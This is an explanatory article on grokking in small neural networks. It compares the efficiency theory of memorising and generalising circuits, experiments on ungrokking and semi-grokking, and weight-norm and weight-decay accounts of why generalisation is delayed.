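Unlike in real training curves, test accuracy in this model jumps straight from 0% to 100%, because every test input has the same two competing logits. The correct answer's logit is the generalising weight, and a wrong answer's logit is the memorising weight. Accuracy switches when the generalising weight becomes the larger of the two. The losses below, which leave out the weight decay penalty, show the switch with the total weight held at 8.

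| Generalising weight | Memorising weight | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.04 | 8.04 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.04 | 4.26 | 0% |
| 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.04 | 1.50 | 0% |
| 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.04 | 1.30 | 100% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 100% |

The theory predicts that test loss falls smoothly while accuracy jumps. In real networks accuracy passes through intermediate values, and Varma told AXRP that the theory breaks down here. A real generalising circuit is more confident on some inputs than on others, so it overtakes the memorising circuit at different times for different inputs.

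### Why the generalising circuit is slow

The simulation does not explain why the generalising circuit forms slowly. It assumes the difference in speed through its starting values of 0.005 and 1, and Varma and colleagues list the cause of this difference among the open questions.

The explanation they find most plausible is that a generalising circuit has several parts that only work together. In modular addition, improving the embedding does little to lower the loss while the later steps of the calculation are still rough, but each memorised example lowers the loss on its own. In the online discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry similarly suggest that memorising one example takes roughly one weight and is therefore easy to start.

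This does not explain how a circuit with many interdependent parts begins to form. Varma suggested on the AXRP podcast that a randomly initialised network may already contain very weak versions of the circuit, which would give gradient descent a small slope to follow.

The generalising circuit is not always the slower one. Dmitry reported that in most of the modular addition networks he had studied with a colleague, generalisation improved rapidly long before training accuracy passed 50%. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured the time to memorise and the time to generalise for networks of different sizes and for different prime moduli, using larger training sets for larger moduli. Formulas fitted to these times predict the network size at which generalisation starts to lag consistently. Extrapolating the formulas implies that no network of any size would consistently grok for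 moduli above about 168. The formulas describe when the third ingredient is present, but because they are only fits to measurements, they do not explain its cause.

### Why memorising costs more as the data grows

So far the generalising circuit has been more efficient by assumption. Varma and colleagues argue that this follows from the amount of training data.

The most efficient network that fits a training set can't become more efficient when an example is added, because any network that fits the larger set also fits the smaller one. If the original network already gets the new example right, it can stay as it is. Otherwise it has to change, and the new network needs a larger norm.

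As the data grows, P should stay constant for a generalising circuit, which gets new examples right, and rise for a memorising circuit, which gets nearly all of them wrong. Kaarel and Dmitry say that a generalising circuit reuses the same weights to raise the correct logit on many examples, while a memorising network uses additional norm for each one.

With only a handful of examples, memorising is presumably more efficient than building a general method. Somewhere between a handful of examples and a large dataset, the two circuits must be equally efficient, and Varma and colleagues call this point the critical dataset size. They expect grokking well above this size but not well below it, where the memorising circuit is more efficient. For some tasks, even the full table of inputs may be smaller than the critical size. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measured a threshold in how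 much of the input table the training set has to cover, and it treats the critical size as the mechanism behind that threshold.

The theory doesn't give a formula for the squared weight norm needed to memorise the training set, but made-up numbers can show how the argument works. Suppose each memorised example needs its own weights, with a squared norm of 1, and the generalising circuit has a squared norm of 400 whatever the size of the training set. The critical size is then 400 examples.

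| Training examples | Generalising to memorising weight, κ = 1.2 | Outcome at κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 8 | all memorising |
| 400 | 1 to 1 | either circuit alone |
| 1,600 | 8 to 1 | all generalising |

At κ = 1.2 the weights shift gradually as the dataset grows. In the two-table model, test accuracy would still jump from 0% to 100% at 400 examples, because it depends only on which weight is larger.

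In this theory, the strength of weight decay, α, does not affect the critical size, because it multiplies every circuit's penalty equally and so cancels when we compare the penalties. Stronger decay lowers the total weight and may change how long the network takes to grok, but it does not change the ratio between the circuits.

Nanda and colleagues had speculated instead that a smaller training set needs stronger weight decay for the network to settle on the generalising solution. Their networks never generalised on addition modulo 53 at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. Under the theory of Varma and colleagues, stronger decay could only have made those networks generalise sooner.

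The efficiency argument also concerns the most efficient circuit of each kind, which training may not find. Varma told AXRP that even the trigonometric method is a family of circuits with different frequencies, and that it isn't clear that gradient descent or Adam can find the most efficient one from every starting point. Two networks trained on the same task could therefore have different critical sizes.

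### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the balance between the circuits depends on the size of the training set, reducing the set should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues considered a network that has grokked and then continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size. It still classifies all the remaining examples correctly, but memorising so few takes less norm than the general method, so weight decay should gradually move the network back to memorising. Training accuracy would stay near perfect while test accuracy fell. They call this ungrokking. In the made-up example, cutting the training set from 1,600 examples to 100 would change the ratio of weights from 8:1 to 1:8.

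Ungrokking is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old abilities when they train on new data. The theory makes more specific predictions about it:

- Removing examples should be enough, without any new ones.
- Final test accuracy should drop sharply as the size of the subset falls past the critical size.
- Final test accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay.

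Near the critical size, the outcome depends on κ. If κ is 2 or more, the network should settle on one circuit, resulting in either ordinary grokking or no grokking. If κ is below 2, the network should keep a substantial amount of both circuits. The memorising circuit would still form first, so test accuracy would rise late, but only to a middling level. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking.

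Semi-grokking also requires test inputs to differ in how strongly each circuit responds to them. In the two-table model, an even mixture would produce a tie on every test input. Varma and colleagues observed both ungrokking and semi-grokking in their experiments, but the theory firmly predicted only ungrokking. If semi-grokking had never appeared, they could have concluded that κ was at least 2, but a grokked network that kept its test accuracy after long training on a handful of examples would have been much harder to explain.

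## How the efficiency explanation fared in experiments

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions of the theory. Memorising should require a larger parameter norm as the training set grows, while generalising should not. Ungrokking should appear abruptly once the dataset is smaller than some size, and its outcome should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Semi-grokking should occur near the critical size if κ is below 2.

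The experiments used nearly the same setting as Nanda and colleagues, a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113, and kept weight decay at 1 except when testing other values. Each step used the whole training set, so an epoch is a single step.

### Separating the two circuits

To measure the efficiency of each circuit, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only that circuit. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers. These follow no rule, so they assumed that the whole parameter norm after training served memorisation. To isolate generalisation, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric algorithm.

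To calculate that share, they listed the logits for all 113 answers on all 12,769 inputs, which gives a vector Z of about 1.44 million numbers. The trigonometric algorithm can only produce combinations of the waves cos(w(a + b − c)), and there are 56 distinct frequencies. Writing u₁ to u₅₆ for these waves, each scaled to length 1, the split is

Z_trig = (Z · u₁) u₁ + … + (Z · u₅₆) u₅₆

Z_rest = Z − Z_trig

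The sum covers every frequency, so researchers can use it without knowing which ones a network uses. Nobody has worked out how these networks memorise, so Varma and colleagues attribute the residual to the memorising circuit.

They acknowledge that this split overstates the generalising circuit. On training examples both circuits favour the right answer, and the trigonometric part includes some of the memorising circuit's contribution. Suppose a network is a pure lookup table for 30% of the pairs, with a logit of 1 for the right answer on those pairs and 0 everywhere else. It has learned no trigonometric structure, but the split assigns 0.30 of each correct training logit to the trigonometric part and 0.70 to the residual. On unseen pairs, where the true logit is 0, it assigns 0.30 to the trigonometric part and −0.30 to the residual.

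Varma and colleagues mention another flaw. They measure a circuit's strength by the size of the correct logit, but the loss depends on how far that logit is above the others.

They applied the split to one randomly chosen grokking run. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm was at its peak. The trigonometric part of the correct logit had overtaken the residual by about step 1,500, but test loss started to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The bias in the split may account for some of the gap between steps 1,500 and 3,500.

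Between steps 200 and 1,500, both parts of the correct logit rose while the norm fell, so the early drop in norm can't have come only from one circuit replacing the other. Varma and colleagues suggest that training was also removing weights that neither circuit needed. Their two-table model doesn't include this effect, because each table has a fixed efficiency.

### Parameter norm and dataset size

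Varma and colleagues trained many single-circuit networks with different random seeds, weight decays and dataset sizes. They sorted the networks into six bands by the size of the correct logit and compared parameter norms within each band. As the efficiency explanation predicts, the norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples in memorising networks but stayed flat in generalising ones.

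The parameter norm of memorising networks rises with dataset size, but this is weak evidence for the efficiency explanation, since almost any account of memorisation would lead us to expect it. The flat norm of generalising networks matters more, because a critical dataset size exists only if the norm needed to memorise rises past the norm needed to generalise while the latter stays flat. However, Varma and colleagues measured generalising networks at large dataset sizes, so assuming that the norm is also flat near the critical size is an extrapolation.

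The results also varied widely between seeds. Across all generalising networks, a larger norm did not seem to go with larger logits. The expected relationship appeared only among runs with the same seed and dataset size but different weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from differences in key frequencies. Memorising networks varied even more, and the most efficient of them needed less norm than generalising networks.

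It is also uncertain how well a network trained on random answers represents the memorising circuit in an ordinary run. One difference is that real addition is symmetric, so a network can store a + b and b + a as one fact. This matters little near the critical size, because only about 80 pairs in a random training set of 1,000 have their mirror image in the set. Shared weights are a more serious concern. In an ordinary run, the memorising circuit may use an embedding that the generalising circuit has already begun to organise. This could make the memorising circuit more or less efficient than one trained alone, and experiments with random answers can't determine which.

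### Ungrokking

To test ungrokking, Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table, then continued training on random subsets of different sizes and measured test accuracy after convergence. Accuracy stayed high for larger subsets and fell to nearly zero for small ones, with a sharp transition between them. The curves of accuracy against subset size overlapped almost perfectly for different strengths of weight decay.

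The starting networks had seen every pair in the table, so their perfect initial accuracy doesn't show that they had generalised. Better evidence is that they kept giving correct answers for pairs they no longer saw, as long as the subset they were then trained on was large enough. If they had memorised the table, weight decay should have gradually erased those answers even with a large subset.

The team repeated the experiment on nine other tasks in modular arithmetic and permutation groups, training for 100,000 further steps on each subset. Test accuracy fell in many cases, often almost to zero, and for most tasks the threshold did not depend on weight decay. The limit on steps might explain some of the exceptions. Varma recalled on AXRP that weaker weight decay slowed ungrokking in the team's unpublished results, so some networks may not have finished.

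These are the strongest results for the theory, because the team predicted them before running the experiments and other accounts of grokking gave little reason to expect them. Varma argued on AXRP that ungrokking is hard to explain if grokking is only the discovery of a good internal representation, since the network already has that representation when training on the smaller subset begins. A random walk that happens to reach a generalising solution also doesn't explain why the network would later leave it. The overlap between results at different weight decays counts against the suggestion by Nanda and colleagues that smaller training sets need stronger decay, at least for the outcome at the end of training.

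The theory does not predict the subset size at which ungrokking begins, and the transition is gradual rather than a true jump. In 70 runs, with ten seeds at each of seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494, networks trained on intermediate-sized subsets settled at middling test accuracy. When Varma and colleagues compared networks with similar norms, accuracy rose smoothly with subset size, and the ratio of the trigonometric part to the residual rose over six orders of magnitude. This gradual shift fits the case where κ is below 2 and both circuits survive.

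### Semi-grokking and its plateaus

Semi-grokking from a fresh start was much harder to produce. The time to grok grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and the estimated critical size was well below any size at which researchers had demonstrated grokking. The random seed also shifts the balance between the circuits, and a small shift has a large effect on accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore chose dataset sizes slightly above their estimate and relied on chance to produce some evenly matched circuits. They trained networks with 10 seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050.

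At least 6 of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training. One of them finished with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time, or went through several plateaus, before generalising fully. The team selected a run with 1,532 examples for closer study. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the parameter norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%.

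Varma and colleagues suspect that each rise happens when the network learns a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the last but slower to learn. The drop in norm fits this idea. But if they are right, the six runs may have been unfinished, and the team guesses that many of them would have grokked fully with more training. In the theory, semi-grokking is a stable mixture of two circuits, so a run that is still on its way to full generalisation does not demonstrate it.

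A plateau could also come from a circuit that works on only part of the table. Such a circuit would conflict with the theory's assumption that no circuits lie between memorising and generalising ones, and test accuracy alone can't distinguish it from an even mixture of the two. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) describes another route to middling accuracy, in which the structure of the training set limits how far grokking can go.

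Other details remain unexplained. In the run that reached 83%, test accuracy spiked several times before it settled, and training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. In the run with 1,532 examples, test loss rose again around epoch 32 million, long after the network had generalised. Varma and colleagues say they do not know why. The theory concerns where training settles, so these late changes suggest either that the network had not yet settled or that something other than efficiency was still affecting it.

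The ungrokking runs that ended at middling accuracy are better evidence for a stable mixture, because they began with a working generalising circuit and didn't need a long time to form one.

### Two estimates of the critical size

Networks trained on the same dataset reached different accuracies depending on their starting weights, which should not happen if the critical size depends only on the task. Grokked networks ended with about 70% test accuracy on subsets of roughly 800 to 1,000 examples, while a fresh network needed about 2,000 to reach 70%. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

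On small datasets, networks that started from a grokked state reached a lower training loss than those that started fresh, so the fresh networks had not found the best solution available. The theory compares the best circuit of each kind, so the lower figure is the better estimate of the point at which the two kinds are equally efficient. The higher figure also reflects how hard it is to find a good generalising circuit from random weights. Neither figure is exact, because starting from a grokked state may bias training towards the generalising circuit even when a more efficient memorising one exists.

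### Model size

Varma and colleagues kept the network size fixed, but Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied it on the same addition task in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They tested one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 64 (the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol) and training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 examples, running 11 seeds for every combination.

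Wider networks needed less data. At width 64, test accuracy was nearly perfect with 3,000 examples, while width 32 needed 4,000. Below these dataset sizes, average test accuracy was intermediate over a range of about 1,000 examples. Huang and colleagues interpret this as semi-grokking, but an average over 11 seeds can also be intermediate because some networks grok and others don't. They do show one run with several plateaus, at width 32 with 3,000 examples.

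They also measured how much each network could memorise, using random answers for the whole table. They gave a + b and b + a the same random answer, which removes the difference in symmetry between random answers and real addition. Wider networks memorised more. Putting the two trends together, Huang and colleagues divide training into four kinds:

| Width | Training examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
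| 8 | 3,000 | The network could not memorise everything; training and test accuracy later rose together |
| 32 | 2,600 | It memorised the training set and never generalised |
| 32 | 3,000 | Semi-grokking |
| 64 | 3,000 | Grokking |

The parameter norm rose during "progression", the paper's term for generalisation in very small networks, but fell during grokking. This supports distinguishing two causes of generalisation. A network that can't memorise its training set has to learn the rule to reduce its training loss, while one that can memorise needs some other pressure to generalise, such as weight decay.

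The scheme also predicts double descent. With little data, widening the network should first help it generalise, then let it memorise everything, and finally let it grok. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy rose with width, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, and rose again, as predicted. With 3,000 examples the dip was shallow, and with 4,000 and 5,000 it disappeared. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip. When they squared the sum before taking the remainder, accuracy with 3,000 examples fell to zero at width 24, which had not happened with plain addition.

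Huang and colleagues ran the most extensive follow-up to the original experiments, but it tests efficiency only indirectly. They identify the critical dataset size from final accuracy and do not compare the norms of the two circuits at each width. The theory doesn't predict whether the critical size should rise or fall with width. If extra width only reduced the parameter norm needed to memorise, wider networks would need more data to grok. They needed less, so either the norm needed to generalise fell by a larger factor or training reached the generalising circuit more easily.

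Another of their experiments is hard to fit into the theory. They mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random answers. Test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than the one that had managed addition alone. In the model of Varma and colleagues, where circuits have separate weights, the random task would add the same parameter norm whichever circuit handled addition, so the balance between the two addition circuits would not change. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to limited capacity. In support, they report that a smaller network was enough when the two tasks had separate weights.

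### How training time affects the threshold

Other researchers have used "critical size" for different quantities. Liu and colleagues define it as the training-set size below which generalisation is impossible, and found that the time to generalise rises steeply as the training set approaches that size. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) applies the term to language models and states that its setting and the phenomenon it explains differ from those of Varma and colleagues.

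Because training time rises so steeply, any experiment with a fixed number of steps will show a threshold, whether or not the circuits are equally efficient there. *When Data Falls Short* puts the critical size at about 25% of the table, citing Varma and colleagues, whose own estimate was below 1,500 examples, or 12%. The networks in *When Data Falls Short* trained for at most 30,000 epochs, while the run with 1,532 examples took 18 million to generalise fully. Similarly, in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), no network trained on 25% of a table modulo 113 grokked within its training budget.

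| Experiment | Training examples | Share of table | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, from a grokked network | 800–1,000 | 6–8% | about 70% |
| Varma and colleagues, fresh start, selected run | 1,532 | 12% | 100% after 18 million epochs |
| Varma and colleagues, fresh start, another run | about 2,000 | 16% | about 70% |
| *When Data Falls Short*, fresh start, modulus 107 | about 2,290 | 20% | no grokking in 30,000 epochs |
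| Huang and colleagues, width 64 | 3,000 | 23% | nearly 100% |
| Huang and colleagues, width 32 | 4,000 | 31% | nearly 100% |

Differences in networks and training methods also contribute to the spread. Still, the time limit changes how we should read one result in *When Data Falls Short*, where a new network generalised from 20% of the table after being trained to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked on another modulus. The paper presents this as grokking below the critical size. If the circuits are in fact equally efficient at a much smaller training set size, 20% is already enough data for the generalising circuit to be the more efficient one, and imitation only helped the network find it sooner.

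### Challenges from other tasks

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that the make-up of the data matters more than its size. They trained an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts about pairs of entities, along with conclusions that follow from two such facts. An everyday equivalent is learning that Ann married Bob and that Bob was born in 1960, then inferring that Ann's spouse was born in 1960. They tested the network on conclusions it had not seen in training.

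Wang and colleagues' model grokked, and it did so faster when the training set contained more conclusions per basic fact. At 18 conclusions per fact, it reached 96.7% test accuracy before it had finished fitting the training set. When they held the ratio at 9 and enlarged the training set by adding entities, the delay before grokking, measured in epochs, hardly changed. They propose replacing the idea of a critical dataset size with that of a critical data distribution.

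Their explanation still relies on efficiency. With N basic facts and φ conclusions per fact, a memorising circuit must store (1 + φ)N items. The generalising circuit they found looks up one fact in its lower layers and the next in its upper layers, so it stores each fact at most twice, or at most 2N items in total. At φ = 9, the memorising circuit stores at least five times as much, whatever the value of N.

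The theory assumes that the generalising circuit needs the same weight norm however large the dataset is. This is reasonable for addition, where one rule covers the whole table, but not when more data means new entities. New entities bring new facts that even a generalising circuit must store, so the norms both circuits need grow together. More data therefore doesn't necessarily make the generalising circuit more efficient relative to the memorising one.

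Generalisation may not last once a network has grokked. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this "anti-grokking" and distinguish it from ungrokking because the dataset never changed. With a small weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell only slightly.

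Prakash and Martin note that their main run falls outside the theory, which assumes weight decay. The run also used squared error instead of cross-entropy, so increasing the logits after a perfect fit would not have lowered the loss. The collapse therefore doesn't contradict the efficiency explanation, but it shows that test accuracy can fall after grokking without a reduction in dataset size.

Few researchers have repeated the ungrokking experiment. Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for networks that are trained from scratch, memorise and never generalise, so their experiments test a different prediction. On the AXRP podcast in 2024, Varma agreed that the theory implies an experiment his team had not done. It would take a network that grokked without weight decay, continue training it on subsets of different sizes, and check whether it ungroks below some threshold. He also proposed using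 the measured efficiencies to predict the gap between training and test performance at any dataset size, which would provide a numerical test of the theory.

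## The weight-norm explanation and the timing of the delay

The theory of Varma and colleagues predicts which circuit a network should end with, but not how many steps the change will take. Other explanations start from the timing. In these accounts, the network drifts slowly, usually because of weight decay, among the many weight settings that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. This argument doesn't require dividing the network into a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

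### The range of norms where networks generalise

Liu and colleagues measured how well a network can perform at different weight norms. For each norm, they rescaled the weights to that norm after every training step, so that training could change only the direction of the weight vector, and recorded the training and test losses at which the network settled. As the norm increases, the training loss falls until the network can fit all the data, then stays near zero. The test loss also falls at first but rises again at larger norms, so networks generalise best in a limited range of norms.

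A network whose weight norm starts above that range quickly fits its training set. The training gradient is then almost zero and weight decay is the main force on the weights, so weak decay means a long delay before the network generalises. A network that starts within the range or somewhat below it should generalise without delay.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another network from 100 examples. When its weights started at half the usual norm, the small network generalised quickly at every weight decay they tried. When they started at twice the usual norm, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised late at a decay of 0.03, and generalised sooner at a decay of 1. The time to fit the training examples did not depend on weight decay, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it.

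They then produced grokking outside arithmetic by enlarging the starting weights and cutting the training set:

- **Handwritten digits.** With 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training set.
- **Film reviews.** With 1,000 reviews and six times the usual starting norm, the network fitted its training set within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000.
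- **Molecules.** With 200 molecules and three times the usual norm, test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps.

None of the three tasks showed grokking with standard starting weights. The standard run on film reviews also had no weight decay, so that comparison changed both the starting weights and the weight decay. The molecule runs had no weight decay, so something else must have moved the weights. These experiments show that grokking can occur outside arithmetic, but only under artificial conditions, and it was less sharp on film reviews than on arithmetic. More training data widens the range of good norms, which shortens or removes the delay.

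Modular addition groks even with standard starting weights, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the embedding. If the embedding places the numbers at random, the rest of the network has to learn roughly p² separate examples for modulus p, compared with about p if the embedding is orderly. The network needs a large weight norm to fit the data with a disordered embedding, and this norm is too large once the embedding improves. In their transformer, the norm rose during memorisation and fell below its starting value during generalisation. Raw images are already close to a good representation, so this problem doesn't arise for them with standard starting weights.

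As the weight norm falls, the network approaches a boundary beyond which it can no longer fit the training set with its current embedding. The training loss begins to rise, and its gradient pushes the network towards embeddings that can fit the data at a smaller norm. In the simplified model that Liu and colleagues analysed, the network then moves along this boundary towards an orderly embedding.

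They also trained the transformer with its norm held at 0.8 times the usual starting value. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, so preventing the drift in norm nearly removed the delay. This is the most direct evidence that the norm matters, but the efficiency explanation also predicts this result. At a small fixed norm, a memorising circuit can't produce large logits, so the network can't first fit the data by memorising and switch later.

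### Lazy and rich training

The norm affects generalisation partly by controlling whether the network learns new features. If a small gradient step corrects an error on input x, the output at another input x′ changes in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights. This function is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far learning on one input carries over to another. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the kernel stays nearly constant, and the network behaves like a model with fixed features. In rich training the kernel changes, because the network learns new features.

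A model with four weights shows how large starting weights can lead from lazy training to grokking:

f(x₁, x₂) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

Suppose the true rule is f = x₁, and the only training example is the input (2, 1) with target 2. Both u's start at 10 and both v's at 0. The gradient makes the v's grow in the ratio 2 to 1, and the model fits the example when they reach 0.08 and 0.04. The u's have hardly moved and the kernel is almost unchanged, so training has been lazy. The learned rule is 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂, which gives 0.4 on the test input (0, 1) instead of the correct 0.

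Now we add weight decay. For coefficients c₁ and c₂, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 2|c₁| + 2|c₂|, because u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|. This sum is 2.4 for the learned rule and 2 for the true one, which is the minimum for any rule that fits the example. Weight decay therefore favours the true rule, but takes a long time to reach it. The training gradient has no effect on u² − v², which starts at 100 for each pair and shrinks only through weight decay. While this difference is large, the kernel scales both inputs equally and the coefficients stay near 0.8 and 0.4. The coefficients start to change appreciably when u² − v² falls to about 1.

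The table assumes that the learning rate times the weight decay is 0.001, that steps are small, and that the model keeps fitting its training example.

| Steps after fitting | Squared norm | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 | 0.38 |
| 3,000 | 2.3 | 0.22 |
| 4,000 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 0.03 |

Most of the fall in norm happens before the test error changes much. The drift also doesn't always help. If the true rule had been 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂, the same drift would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

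*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general version of this. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. With large starting weights and small weight decay, training first stays near the solution that a fixed kernel would find. Much later, it moves towards a minimum-norm solution in regression or a maximum-margin solution in classification. The margin is the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one. A maximum-margin solution makes the smallest margin on the training set as large as possible for a given norm. Test accuracy rises late if the later solution generalises and the kernel solution does not.

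Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) obtained the delay without weight decay in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They could induce or remove grokking in polynomial regression, digit recognition and modular addition by adjusting a parameter that controls how lazy training is. Multiplying a network's output by a large factor makes training lazier, because small changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. The network first fits the data with its initial features, and the small remaining training loss then slowly changes those features. In this explanation, the delay depends on how fast the features change, which need not depend on how fast the norm falls.

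### The weight-decay clock

When weight decay drives the drift, we can estimate how long it takes. Let η be the learning rate and λ the weight decay, and suppose the training gradient has vanished. Each step of AdamW then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, so the squared norm V shrinks by a factor of

(1 − ηλ)² ≈ 1 − 2ηλ

After t steps it is V_mem e^(−2ηλt), where V_mem is its value when the network has memorised the training set. If the network generalises when the squared norm reaches V_post, the delay is

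t ≈ ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ)

Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the delay. The norms matter much less, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of their ratio. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a tenfold reduction in squared norm takes about 1,150 steps and a hundredfold reduction about 2,300.

Liu and colleagues found that the time a transformer took to generalise on modular addition was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude, although some random seeds were consistently slower than others. On handwritten digits, this relation held only for weight decays between roughly 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the networks generalised sooner than the relation predicts.

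Weight decay alone would shrink the weights until the network no longer fit its training data, but the training gradient returns and opposes the shrinkage whenever the fit starts to worsen. In the analysis by Boursier and colleagues (2025), training with small weight decay quickly reaches the set of solutions that fit the data, then moves slowly along this set towards lower norms, over a time of order 1/λ. In the four-weight model, the squared norm at first falls almost as fast as it would under weight decay alone, then levels off at 2.

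Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, identifies which part of this slow motion affects generalisation. In a linear model, the training loss fixes any combination of weights that changes a training prediction. Some other combinations change no prediction on any input, so their decay doesn't affect generalisation. The remaining combinations change predictions only on unseen inputs, and Kim calls this part of weight space the grokking subspace. For instance, if every training input has x₂ = 0, the coefficient of x₂ belongs to this subspace. Only weight decay acts on this coefficient, and the test error falls as it shrinks. In a synthetic model, Kim enlarged such components without changing any training prediction, and the delay grew with the logarithm of the enlargement, as the formula requires.

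Kim also shows that momentum can change the clock. With momentum, each step repeats a fraction β of the previous one. If weight decay is a penalty in the loss, its steady pull accumulates to 1/(1 − β) times its size, and the delay is approximately proportional to

(1 − β) / (ηλ)

With β = 0.9 and ηλ = 0.0001, a component in the grokking subspace shrinks tenfold in about 2,300 steps, compared with 23,000 without momentum. This speed-up disappears if weight decay acts directly on the weights, because it then bypasses the momentum. Most grokking experiments use AdamW, which applies weight decay directly, so they should not show the speed-up, though Kim's theory doesn't cover adaptive optimisers.

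On modular addition, Kim found that the delay was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with an exponent of 1.01. He states that the theory does not explain grokking without weight decay, the learning of new features, or the sudden jump in test accuracy.

### How weight decay can drive feature learning

Kim's linear model groks with fixed features, so a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) is not evidence that a network has learned new features. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* and propose a way that weight decay could also drive feature learning.

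Their theory assumes squared error and an L2 penalty. The penalty pulls the outputs slightly below their targets, so some error remains even when every training answer is right. For a network with one hidden layer, they split the target into components, each with a strength Λ in the kernel. If the kernel stayed fixed, the fraction of a component left unlearned would be

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the weight decay in units that account for how the loss is averaged. With λ = 0.05, a component of strength 10 is 99% learned, while one of strength 0.1 is only half learned. The largest relative errors are therefore in the components that the current features represent poorly.

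This leftover error then changes the kernel. Pracher and colleagues assume that correcting the error in a component that the task requires also strengthens that component in the kernel. Weight decay weakens it at the same time, and the balance between the two effects shifts at a rate set by ηλ. If weight decay is too strong, the component stops growing before it is strong enough for the network to generalise. As in the analysis by Liu and colleagues, weight decay matters because it prevents a perfect fit, leaving training error that improves the features.

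To test the timing, they trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates (η) and 90 weight decays (λ). Each network had 256 hidden neurons and trained for 24,000 steps. When the product ηλ was small, the networks memorised the training data but did not generalise before training ended. Larger products led to grokking. Still stronger decay made networks lose their fit to the training data or never reach it, and very large learning rates made training unstable. Among the networks that grokked, the step at which test accuracy reached 10% was proportional to 1/(ηλ). In a smaller grid of 1,890 transformers, the step at which test accuracy reached 80% scaled the same way.

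The grid is dense in learning rate and weight decay, but every network of a given type used the same random seed and training set. The grid is also stronger evidence for the timing of the delay than for the mechanism behind it. The theory gives the shape of the boundary between memorising and grokking, but Pracher and colleagues chose the theory's parameters to match the observed boundary. The fitted values imply that the kernel component had to grow by only about 0.03% for the network to generalise, and that it grew 25 times more slowly than the simplified equations predict. Pracher and colleagues say the fit does not determine how much the kernel really grew.

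A second experiment tests the role of features more directly. Pracher and colleagues trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, giving both networks in each pair the same starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pushed its kernel towards that of a trained teacher network. Both then trained in the same way. On average, test accuracy reached 50% at about step 13,500 with the penalty and at step 20,200 without it. Better early features therefore shortened the delay at the same learning rate and weight decay. However, the teacher's kernel carries information about the task, so the experiment doesn't show that leftover error builds such features in ordinary training.

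### How closely the delay follows the formula

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* tests the formula in 293 runs, mostly with a one-layer transformer on modular addition. In the formula, the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of squared norms, divided by a shrinkage rate of at least ηλ for AdamW. The table shows the results of the paper's experiment with different weight decays, which used modulus 97, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten seeds for each value. The norms are squared. "Final" means after grokking, or when training stopped in runs that never grokked.

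| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking | Norm at memorisation | Final norm | Adjusted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 625 |
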